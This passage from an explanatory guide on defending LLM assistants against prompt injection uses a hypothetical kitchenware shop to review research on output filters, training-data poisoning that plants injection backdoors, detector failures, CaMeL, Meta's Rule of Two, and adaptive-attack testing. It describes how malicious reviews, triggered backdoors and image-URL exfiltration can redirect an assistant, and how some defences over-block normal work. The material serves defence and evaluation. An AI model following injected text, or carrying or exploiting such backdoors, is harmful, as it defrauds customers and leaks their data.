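The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any answer containing pieces of the system prompt, and no wording can override that rule. But the filter had a complete copy of the secrets, and it checked for nearly the same thing as the scoring program, which also counted only exact matches. If the model had paraphrased its instructions or encoded a secret, the filter would have let the answer through and the scoring program would not have counted it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs have this weakness. The result therefore shows only that the filter stopped word-for-word leaks.

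They also did not measure how many good answers the filter blocked. This would matter to the kitchenware shop if its system prompt included the returns policy, because a filter that blocked any text copied from the prompt would stop the assistant from quoting the policy to customers. The shop could limit the filter to secrets, but it would do better to keep secrets out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

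Whether the method works for other harms depends on whether the shop can list in advance what an answer must not contain:

- **Fraudulent links:** The shop cannot list every fraudulent address, but it can list its own and block all others. This would have stopped the malicious review that sent customers to a stranger's returns page.
- **Personal data:** A customer's address is a correct answer in her own conversation and a leak in anyone else's. The filter would need to know who is asking.
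- **False or slanted claims:** No list of forbidden text covers every way to say that a good kettle is dangerous, or that a rival's is better.
- **Actions:** If an injection makes the assistant issue a refund, the money has gone before the filter receives an answer to check. Only limits on the tool itself can prevent this.

Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends its product by name. This is a reason for caution about the broad conclusion that deployers should keep sensitive systems away from the public until tools like Swept AI's have checked them. The narrower conclusion, that fixed code is more reliable than asking a model to guard a secret, does not depend on the company's interests.

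The study also gives a rough idea of how more recent models cope without added defences. With their normal safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all three secrets. Gemini and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude took 300 rounds to reach its highest score. But each model also acted as its own attacker, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

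### When the model has a backdoor for injections

Every defence that relies on the model to resist injections works only if no attacker has tampered with its training. An attacker who has poisoned the training data can teach the model to follow injected instructions when a trigger is present.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples, 2% of which they had poisoned. In the poisoned examples, a trigger surrounded a second instruction, and the answer followed that instruction instead of the main one. The second instructions were harmless, so a filter for harmful content would have found nothing. They then trained the models with StruQ or SecAlign, as a careful developer might.

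They measured the result on four tasks. In the phishing and advertising tasks, the injected text tried to make the model give out a fraudulent address or promote a company. In the third task, it asked an unrelated question. In the fourth, it asked for a password that the system prompt told the model to keep secret. The table gives the range across the three models, and the columns for ordinary injections use the best of the five well-known attacks on each model:

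| Task | StruQ, ordinary injection | StruQ, with trigger | SecAlign, ordinary injection | SecAlign, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7–39% | 96–100% | 0–0.4% | 98% |
| Advertising | 9–18% | 100% | 1–2% | 50–100% |
| Unrelated question | 1–33% | 93–98% | 0–1% | 90–99% |
| Revealing a password | 18–32% | 74–89% | 10–56% | 59–63% |

SecAlign stopped almost all ordinary injections in the first three tasks, but the trigger restored nearly all of their original success rate, except on Mistral in the advertising task, where the rate was 50%. The trigger made less difference in the password task, partly because SecAlign was already failing to stop ordinary injections. On Mistral, an ordinary injection obtained the password 56% of the time, and the backdoor raised this only to 63%.

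In the phishing task on Qwen2-7B, 500 poisoned examples (0.5%) worked about as well as 2,000. With 100 examples (0.1%), the attack worked about 70% of the time without a defence but only about 7% of the time after StruQ training. This kind of defence may therefore still help developers who can keep the number of poisoned examples very small.

Finding and removing the backdoor was harder. The poisoned models scored at most 0.5 percentage points lower on a general knowledge test. Filters that look for unnatural training text did not work, because they scored the poisoned examples as more natural than the clean ones. The researchers also replaced many of each model's weights with those of the original pre-trained model and fine-tuned it again on clean data. This eliminated the phishing attack on Llama, but the advertising attack still worked 50% of the time on Llama and more than 90% of the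 time on the other two models.

The paper's title claims that these attacks "nullify" defence methods, which is broader than its experiments support. They covered two kinds of training and three kinds of added reminder, but no separate detectors that screen incoming text. A detector might still flag the injected instruction, since the attacker has to write one next to the trigger. Code that blocks unfamiliar links would work as well as before, because it does not depend on the model's training.

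### Poisoning that needs no trigger

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, taught models to obey injected text in general. Their method, PoisonedAlign, targets alignment, the later training meant to make a model helpful and safe. The poisoned examples train the model to answer an injected request instead of the original one. Ordinary injections then work better, so an attacker does not need a secret phrase.

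In the main experiments, the researchers added 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. They then measured how often a standard injection made each model do the attacker's task correctly and neglect its own, averaged over 49 pairs of tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.22 | 0.54 |
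| Falcon 7B | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The researchers trained GPT-4o mini with a different method because they could reach it only through a commercial fine-tuning service. On a second dataset, the increases ranged from 0.06 to 0.33 across the five models. All the models were already fairly easy to attack after clean training, and PoisonedAlign made them easier to attack. Scores on standard ability tests changed by less than two percentage points in most cases.

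Shao and colleagues also tried two backdoor detectors, one of which, BEAT, examines messages while the model is running. It combines each message with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, and raises an alarm if the model's response changes sharply. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model and worded the injection. With a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught between 12% and 100% of the injections on a model poisoned through preference training. On a model poisoned through ordinary fine-tuning, it caught at most 25% and sometimes none. It also caught up to 81% on the original, unpoisoned Llama, so an alarm from BEAT is better evidence about a message's wording than about whether the model is safe.

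BAIT, one of the scanners in Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, did not distinguish the poisoned model from the clean one. It flags any model that scores above 0.90, and after preference training the clean model scored 0.9802 and the poisoned one 0.9798, so it flagged both. PoisonedAlign does not plant the fixed response that BAIT looks for. Shao and colleagues did not test any defences designed for prompt injection, such as SecAlign, so it is unknown how much of the added weakness such defences would remove.

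### How far the results apply to larger models

Nearly all the models in these two poisoning studies had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. The experiments show that defensive training can leave a backdoor in place, but not how often this would happen in a leading commercial model, whose supplier may train it against injections with many more than the 20,000 or so examples used here.

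Poisoning research on other kinds of backdoor gives mixed evidence. Souly and colleagues found larger models no harder to poison, and in *Sleeper Agents* the largest models kept their backdoors best. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pre-training did not survive later training. Both of the newer studies poisoned a later stage, which leaves less training afterward to remove a backdoor. Shao and colleagues also suspect that models that follow instructions well are easier to corrupt, because the two most capable of the four open-weight models were affected most.

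The objection about model size is also weaker for a small deployer. The shop might well fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on about a thousand past conversations, some of them bought from a stranger, which is close to the PoisonedAlign experiment. It should therefore test how the model responds to injections before and after fine-tuning, as it does with improper requests. If the fine-tuned model follows more injections, the shop should check the new training data first.

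Such a test would catch PoisonedAlign but could easily miss a backdoor with a trigger. A model with Chen and colleagues' backdoor could resist every ordinary injection in the shop's test set and still follow an injected instruction in a review that contained the trigger phrase.

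## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

If no defence can guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious review, the deployer has to plan for the possibility that it will follow one. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection, recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into using its own powers for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program by making it check whose request it is carrying out, but a language model cannot make that check reliably.

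David C concludes that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the assistant's tools. In the kitchenware shop, such an attacker could look up other people's orders and repeatedly issue €50 refunds. The limits therefore have to come from ordinary code, which applies the same rule whatever the model has read. He also cites a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who posts a review cannot issue refunds, so a model reading that review should not be able to either. David C suggests that an application may not be a good use for a language model if the business cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

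### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs in which text from outsiders cannot trigger a consequential action, though all of them make the assistant less flexible.

The strictest limit is a fixed menu of actions. The model reads the customer's message and picks an entry from a list the shop has written, such as "show my last order" or "open the returns form". Software carries out the choice and shows the customer the result without passing it back to the model. A malicious review has no effect, because the model never reads reviews. A customer who types a malicious message gets, at worst, a different entry from the same list. But the shop has to think of every request in advance, and the assistant can no longer answer questions from reviews, such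 as whether buyers find a certain kettle noisy.

A more flexible assistant makes a plan before it reads anything from outsiders. Suppose a customer asks for an email summarising the reviews of her kettle. The model sees only this request and plans two tool calls, one to fetch the reviews and one to send an email to the address on her account. The software then runs only those calls. If a review contains an instruction to issue a refund, the software won't issue one because the plan doesn't include it, but the review can still influence the text of the email.

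Planning does not protect the shop from the customer, because the customer's message determines the plan. Deleting that message before the model writes its reply can help. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to make it offer a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes the quote from the search results alone.

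In 2023, Willison proposed a design with two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads outsiders' text. Ordinary software stores each of the quarantined model's answers under a label, such as $SUMMARY. The privileged model can have the software email $SUMMARY to the customer, but it never receives outsiders' text or the quarantined model's answers, so instructions in them cannot reach it.

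If the privileged model needs to see an answer, the software can restrict the answer to a number or to yes or no. The shop could run the quarantined model separately on each review, ask whether the buyer mentions a leak, and count the answers in code. A malicious review could then falsify only its own answer.

Many of these designs also depend on when the assistant loses its tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses proof-checking software to examine 25 small assistants with fixed plans. It compares each one with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys outsiders' text. The assistant counts as secure if an injection reveals nothing about the user's data that the attacker could not also learn from the twin.

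According to the main theorem, an assistant is secure in this sense if the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the assistant first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the attacker cannot see the timing of the assistant's actions. Withdrawing the tools later is not enough, because an assistant that reads a malicious email and then a secret could send the secret before it loses its ability to send messages.

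The theorem covers leaks but not unwanted refunds. It also doesn't apply to assistants whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, which is how the shop's assistant works now.

### CaMeL's tracking of where values came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines planning and a quarantined model with a record of where each piece of data came from. It could handle the customer's request for a summary as follows:

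1. The privileged model reads only her request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs a summary of the reviews, the quarantined model writes it.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The summary inherits the tags of the reviews.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the shop's policy. The policy might allow an email to an address from the customer's account but not to one from a review.

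Rewording an injection does not help an attacker against CaMeL, because CaMeL does not try to recognise malicious wording. It also works with a rented model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes it as a layer around the model that needs no access to the model's internals. The paper also warns that some Python features make it hard to check in advance where a program could send data.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL completed 77% of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo test under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. None of the injections CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, so it would more than double the shop's bill from its supplier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise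 in LLM Agent Systems* puts CaMeL's task completion at only 67%, perhaps because the figure comes from a different model or version.

Both figures may be too high for more open-ended work, because only six of AgentDojo's tasks require the assistant to change its plan after finding something out. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a checkout page might tell the assistant to log in first, which is a legitimate instruction from an outside source. They compared CaMeL with three other defences that restrict the assistant's actions:

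- **Tool Filter** removes any tool that does not seem necessary for the request.
- **Progent** checks each tool call against a set of rules, which a model writes and can update during the task.
- **DRIFT** plans first, but another check can approve departures from the plan.

The table gives the range across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
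|---|---|---|
| None | 52–60% | 12–38% |
| Tool Filter | 2–8% | 0–4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7–25% | 0–2% |
| DRIFT | 30–37% | 1–3% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because its program could not adapt to what it found. The researchers had also told the assistants never to ask for confirmation, so the test does not show how well these defences would do if a person could approve a change of plan. The result matters less to the shop than to the maker of a general-purpose assistant, because most of the shop's customers want one of a few things, and a program can plan for those in advance.

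CaMeL can also leak information indirectly, as its designers showed. If a program stops with an error only when a private value meets some condition, an outsider who can see whether the next step happened learns something about that value.

### Attacks that adapt to these defences

Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated filters and defensive training that had done well against fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues argue that defences outside the model could also fail against adaptive attacks, because developers have mostly tested these defences on fixed attacks too. Their June 2026 paper proposes a thorough test and reports a small experiment.

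The proposed test would cover several defences, including CaMeL and Progent, on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases and a second benchmark. The attacker would know each defence's rules and would try to disguise where text came from, persuade the person who approves actions, and probe for indirect leaks. Testers would record how often each system asked for approval.

The experiment covered only Progent, running on Qwen2.5-7B, with eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings: banking, the messaging service Slack, and office work. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single adaptive attack by hand. It presented the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, in the hope that the model behind Progent's rules would allow it. They ran everything three times and averaged the results:

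| | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's task completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped, but the last column is weak evidence that it can resist a determined attacker. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one, and Narisetty and colleagues think its gentler wording may have made the assistant less likely to obey. In the office setting, no attack worked even without a defence, so those results can't show whether Progent helps. The defended assistant also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The work is not peer-reviewed, and Narisetty and colleagues' company, LaunchSafe, builds its products on this type of defence.

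*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test of ten defences on five main models. Another AI model revised each injection over six rounds, and its only feedback was whether its attempts had worked. On GPT-4o mini, the success rate of attacks on the detector PIGuard rose from 0% to 28%. Defences that restrict actions held up better, with the rate rising from 2.6% to 6.4% for DRIFT and reaching 7.7% for Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in normal task completion on four of the five models. The simulated attacker had no information about which defence it faced, so neither study shows how well CaMeL would withstand an attacker who had studied its policy.

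Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are riskier. Without a defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o mini worked 87.5% of the time when the user let outside text determine the action, for example by asking the assistant to do everything on an online to-do list, compared with at most 64% when the user named the action. The shop can reduce this risk by having customers choose a specific action, such as returning an item, before the assistant reads anything else.

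### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for deployers who cannot build a system like CaMeL. Until models can reliably resist injections, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It processes untrusted input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

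An assistant that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an email assistant that an attacker tricks into forwarding private messages. The deployer could let it read only trusted senders' emails (removing A), keep it away from private data (removing B), or let it send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft (removing C).

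The shop's current assistant breaks the rule because it reads text from strangers (customers and reviewers), has access to the private order database, and can make changes by issuing refunds. But an assistant that follows the rule can still cause serious harm.

The attack on bunq's banking assistant needed only two of the three abilities covered by Meta's Agents Rule of Two, processing untrusted input and accessing sensitive systems or private data, because the assistant could show the customer a fraudulent login request without contacting anyone else or changing anything. Meta says the rule is not enough to prevent misinformation in an assistant's answers, but counts such misinformation among the less serious results of an injection. That seems too optimistic when the misinformation sends a bank customer to a fraudster.

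An assistant with only A and C can also be dangerous. The notification tool in Kaya and colleagues' simulated shop could post an attacker's web address to the whole company without access to private data. Whether the rule allows such a tool depends on whether the deployer counts the staff channel as a sensitive system.

The Instagram thefts show that supervision depends on who gives the approval. Meta's support assistant appears to have had all three properties, so under the rule it needed approval before it changed an account's email address. Because the person in the chat was the attacker, that approval had to come from the account's owner, through an address or device Meta already had on record.

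Removing untrusted input does not help if the model has a backdoor, since an employee's ordinary message could contain the trigger. Meta also acknowledges that some background jobs fit the rule badly because nobody is there to approve their actions. The rule is useful for spotting the most dangerous combinations, but an assistant that passes it may still be unsafe.

### Permissions, limits, links and sessions

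Older security measures can prevent many of these harms without a special design. The most valuable one for the shop is to give the assistant the customer's permissions instead of its own. At present, anyone who knows an order number can read that order. If the program identifies the customer by login and returns only that customer's orders, a stranger who deceives the assistant can read only his own. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving the assistant no more access than the user has, and less where possible.

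OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that work only for one task and one resource. Trusted software should store longer-lasting credentials outside the model's input, where the model cannot reveal them.

It also advises placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. The payment program should enforce the refund limit, because anyone who found another way to call that program would bypass a check in the chat software.

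The deployer has to limit the kinds of action an assistant can take, as well as how much it can spend. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant that pays invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the price may both be acceptable, but nobody authorised a new contract.

Links and images can carry private data out of a conversation. An injection might make the assistant display an image whose URL contains the customer's home address. Her browser would fetch the image automatically, sending the home address to the attacker's server. A link works the same way if she clicks it. The shop should switch off images from other websites and allow only links that its own code has supplied. If the assistant can open web pages, it should not open URLs that the model has composed, since these can carry data out too.

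Separate sessions stop malicious text in one conversation from affecting the next. Each customer should have a separate session, and risky jobs should start in a new one. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session, in which an assistant searches the web first and then loses its ability to communicate before it opens private records. But if the software copies a summary of an old session into a new one, the summary may contain the attacker's instruction, and so may stored memories about customers.

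### When confirmation becomes a habit

Human approval protects the shop only if the person looks at each request. If an employee had to approve all of the shop's refunds, 40 a day, and one a month was fraudulent, she would see about 1,200 genuine refunds for every fraudulent one and would soon have little reason to read them closely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading requests that annoy them. This warning is based on earlier research into mental fatigue and privacy notices, not on tests of assistants, so it is not known how often this happens with assistants.

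The shop can keep approval requests rare by letting code approve routine refunds and sending only unusual ones to an employee. OpenAI recommends that each request show the approver the proposed effect, the record it would change and where the money or data would go, not just the name of a familiar service. The shop's software should build this description from the tool call, because an injection could make the model describe a harmful action as harmless.

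The approval should apply to one exact action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, approves a reply to an email, but the software records only that the assistant may send one message. A malicious email makes the assistant send her private data first, which uses up the approval, so the software blocks her reply. If the approval covers only the exact text of her reply, the software blocks the private data instead. An attacker who can see the timing of messages might still learn something, but much less.

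Approval also has to come from the right person, because a customer's confirmation can protect her from a malicious review but not the shop from a dishonest customer. Approval also doesn't undo what the assistant has already read.

### Redesigning the shop's refunds

The shop's original €50 limit applies to each refund separately, so an attacker could take €5,000 by requesting a hundred refunds of €50.

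In the new design, the model chooses only an item from the customer's order and a reason from a fixed list. Code supplies or checks everything else. The figures are examples that the shop can adjust:

| Value | Where it comes from | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her login, or a one-time code sent to the email address on the order | The model cannot change it |
| Order number | The customer's own list of orders | The order belongs to her and arrived within the last 30 days |
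| Item | The model's choice | The item is in that order, and the shop has not already refunded it |
| Amount | The price in the payment record | All refunds for the order add up to no more than €50 |
| Recipient | The card or account that paid | The tool has no field for any other |
| Running totals | The shop's refund records | No more than €100 per customer in 90 days, or €500 a day for the whole shop |
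| Approval | The customer's click on a form that the shop's code displays | It matches this item, amount and card, works once and expires after ten minutes |

The part of the assistant that reads reviews has no refund tool. When the customer with the leaking kettle asks for her money back, the software starts a new session without any retrieved text. The model selects the kettle, the code looks up the €34 price, and the form shows the amount and the last four digits of her card. She clicks, and the payment program runs all the checks again before it pays.

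A malicious review can no longer make the assistant issue a refund, change its amount or send it to someone else. It can still make the assistant give bad information about a kettle or wrongly tell a customer that she has no right to a refund. It can also make the assistant give her a fraudster's phone number or postal address, which a filter for links would miss. The shop can make this less likely to work by having code display its official returns instructions beside every answer about returns.

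Code also cannot check whether a kettle really leaks. A dishonest customer can lie to the assistant just as he could to an employee, but he can get back only what he paid. If this happens often, the shop can wait until the kettle arrives before issuing the refund.

The new design is less convenient for some honest customers:

- Customers without an account have to enter a one-time code.
- Someone who received the kettle as a gift cannot have the money sent to her own card.
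- A customer who has closed the original card account needs help from an employee.
- The assistant cannot offer €10 for a scratch, or refund an €80 pan.
- On a busy day, genuine refunds may reach the €500 limit and have to wait.

An employee can handle all these cases. If too many customers need an employee, the shop could raise the limits, but it would then lose more in a successful attack.

### Backdoored models and harmful answers

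The checks on refunds work equally well if the model has a backdoor, because none of them relies on the model's judgement. *Compositional Threat Analysis* argues that such controls are stronger than searching a model's weights for hidden behaviour. The search has to cover anything the model might do, whereas the refund program only has to check whether one payment follows the refund rules. Limiting the assistant to the customer's permissions, blocking unfamiliar links and having code build the confirmation form also contain a backdoored model.

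Designs that rely on a trustworthy plan offer less protection. If the privileged model's backdoor trigger is a brand name in the customer's own request, the model could write a harmful plan without ever seeing the reviews. Dongol's proofs assume a trustworthy planner for this reason. CaMeL's interpreter would still block any tool call that broke the shop's policy, but not a harmful call that the policy allowed. If the backdoored model also writes Progent's rules, it could permit its own harmful action, so a person should write any rules that involve money.

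None of these controls helps when the harm lies in the answer itself. A model poisoned to favour one brand of kettle can do so without tools, links or private data, and each answer may look like ordinary advice. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such harms, including a misleading summary of a malicious document.

The shop can have the model write fewer answers in its own words. Code can display prices, the returns policy and technical details from the shop's own records, and an employee can write the comparisons between brands. This would make the assistant less conversational, but the shop could accept that for questions where bad advice might injure someone. If a customer asks whether a recalled kettle is safe to use, the assistant should show the manufacturer's recall notice word for word.

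## Testing and monitoring the assistant

A supplier's published test results are only a rough guide to how a finished assistant will behave, because the same model can be safe in one piece of software and easy to attack in another. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

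Which model resists attacks better can depend on the task. In July 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards. When operating a computer, Opus 5 fell to 0.54% of attack attempts and Claude Sonnet 5 to 2.25%. When using a web browser, Opus 5 fell to 3.70% and Sonnet 5 to 0.93%.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that only Anthropic's showed how the success rate of attacks rose with repeated attempts. The kitchenware shop therefore has to test its own assistant, with the system prompt, plugin, documents and tools it will have when customers use it.

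### A test plan for the shop

The plan starts with what an attacker might want and every route by which text reaches the model. For the shop, these routes are the chat window, the stored conversation history, reviews, manufacturers' product descriptions, the names and delivery notes in orders, and the results of tool calls. Each test combines a goal and a route with a normal request that the assistant should still handle:

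| Attacker's goal | Route | Evidence of success | Normal request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain an undeserved refund | Chat, forged history | The payment record | A refund for a leaking kettle |
| Read someone else's order | Chat | The reply contains a marker from a test order | "Where is my order?" |
| Send customers to a false returns page | Review, product description | The reply contains an address that is not the shop's | "How do I return this?" |
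| Turn customers against a product | Review | A person judges the reply | A comparison of two kettles |
| Make the assistant claim to be out of service | Review | The reply contains the false claim | Any product question |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios designed in a similar way for a public competition. Each scenario had a harmless user task, a fixed place for the injected text, a harmful action and written criteria for success. The harmful action was always related to the task. For example, an assistant checking for urgent emails might mark an email about a contract deadline as read. The shop should likewise test a false returns address in a conversation about returns, because an attacker would probably use it there.

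In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant carried out the action and its reply gave no sign of it. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model judged the reply. The 464 participants found 8,648 successful attacks in about 272,000 attempts, and all 13 models failed at least once. A tester who reads only the replies could therefore miss a successful attack.

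Recording how far each attack gets also helps. If the model requests a forbidden refund and the payment program blocks it, the shop loses nothing, but the result still shows that the attacker deceived the model.

The shop should report the success rate for each attack goal separately, because an average across very different harms does little to help decide what to fix. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a guide from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five attacks that succeeded 57% of the time on average. One sent a harmless email to a stranger, while another stole and deleted a user's files and demanded a ransom.

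### Measuring attacks and normal work together

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the shop also needs to measure how often the assistant completes its tasks, with and without an attack. It also needs to measure false refusals, the share of legitimate requests that the assistant or its filters reject. The tests for false refusals should include harmless text that looks suspicious, such as a customer writing "ignore my last message, I've found the receipt" or a review quoting the safety instructions in a kettle's manual.

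A single measure of a detector's performance can be misleading. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a detector on their own malicious pop-ups, which reduced the share of runs in which an attack achieved its final goal from about 90% to zero. But the detector's false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of assistant and 76.7% for another. Some other detectors raised no false alarms but missed every attack.

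Normal tasks need repeated runs as well. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of banking tasks for AI assistants, measures reliability by running each task eight times. If c of the eight runs succeed, the chance that k runs chosen from them all succeeded is

C(c, k) / C(8, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The measure averages this over all tasks. If the shop's assistant handled a refund correctly in six of eight runs, the result for two runs would be 15/28, or 54%.

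In one of *Bank-World*'s settings, models attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. A Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while a Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once and six all eight times. For routine jobs such as order tracking, the shop would probably do better with the Claude model, because customers expect the assistant to work the first time.

### PIArena and the limits of a single benchmark

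A defence may perform differently in the shop's assistant than on a public benchmark. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that runs different attacks and defences on the same tasks. Its 13 datasets cover tasks such as answering questions from documents, summarising reports and completing code. The injected text is meant to make the model give the user a phishing link, promote a product, falsely claim that the user's access has expired, or imitate a technical failure.

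The researchers tested eight defences. PISanitizer, DataFilter and PromptArmor try to clean the text, and SecAlign++ is their name for Meta SecAlign, the specially trained model. The other four are detectors. They also ran all eight on benchmarks that other researchers had written. The table shows attack success rates on five of these. OPI and SEP consist of general text tasks, while the other three test assistants that take actions:

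| Defence | OPI | SEP | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| DataFilter | 7% | 1% | 8% | 3% | 27% |
| PromptArmor | 31% | 69% | 6% | 1% | 37% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% | 25% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% |
| AttentionTracker | 0% | 0% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
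| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

DataSentinel stopped every attack in the OPI benchmark but almost none in AgentDyn. PISanitizer, developed by some of the same researchers, worked very well on SEP but did not help on WASP. The benchmarks used different models, and the researchers shortened WASP to single web pages, so the best comparison for each result is the "None" row in its column.

Some defences with low attack success rates also prevented much of the assistant's normal work. With PromptArmor, only 1% of attacks on AgentDyn succeeded, but the assistant completed only 6% of its normal tasks, compared with 56% without a defence. On PIArena's own datasets, AttentionTracker stopped nearly all attacks but lowered the average score for normal work from 0.74 to 0.15. On several of these datasets, it blocked almost everything.

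Geng and colleagues did not measure how well assistants with detectors did their normal tasks under attack, because a detector that flags a document prevents any answer. The shop should count a blocked answer as a failed task. Otherwise, its tests would not count it as a failure when a stranger posts a review that sets off the detector and stops the assistant from answering questions about a kettle.

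PIArena also includes false information that contains no instruction. Without a defence, such text produced the attacker's answer 81% of the time. With seven of the eight defences, it still did so 44–82% of the time. The eighth, AttentionTracker, reduced the rate to 1%, but only by blocking practically all the documents. A review that falsely reports a recall would be this kind of attack. It contains no command for a filter to find, so the shop would have to check the claim against the manufacturer's recall notices.

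### How many attempts are enough

A test with no successful attacks still leaves room for a serious weakness. The calculation is the same as for a scanner that raises no false alarms on clean models. If n independent attempts all fail, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true success rate p is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all 10 test attempts, its true success rate could still be about 26%. After 100 failed attempts, the rate could be 3%, and after 300, about 1%. Even at 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

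Anthropic's coding tests show that repeated attack attempts can be far from independent. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. In the computer-use tests, all of the roughly 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. The attack worked about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the others, so the average of 0.54% did not match the success rate in any scenario.

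An older model showed the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the second figure would have been 99%.

Attempts that repeat the same text are especially likely to succeed or fail together. If the shop runs 30 different texts ten times each, its 300 results may be closer to 30 independent tests than to 300. It should report both the number of texts that worked at least once and the share of all attempts that worked.

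Blocking an attacker early greatly reduces their chance of success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the shop blocks them after ten, the chance falls to about 10%. Blocking works less well against a malicious review, because innocent customers trigger each attempt.

### Adaptive tests without publishing attack text

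Tests that use only fixed attacks miss much of this risk, as Nasr and colleagues showed. CAISI demonstrated a fair way to test adaptive attacks. Its testers wrote new attacks against a Claude model from October 2024 using a random selection of tasks, then tried them on tasks they had set aside, because an attack tuned to one task may not work on others. The success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

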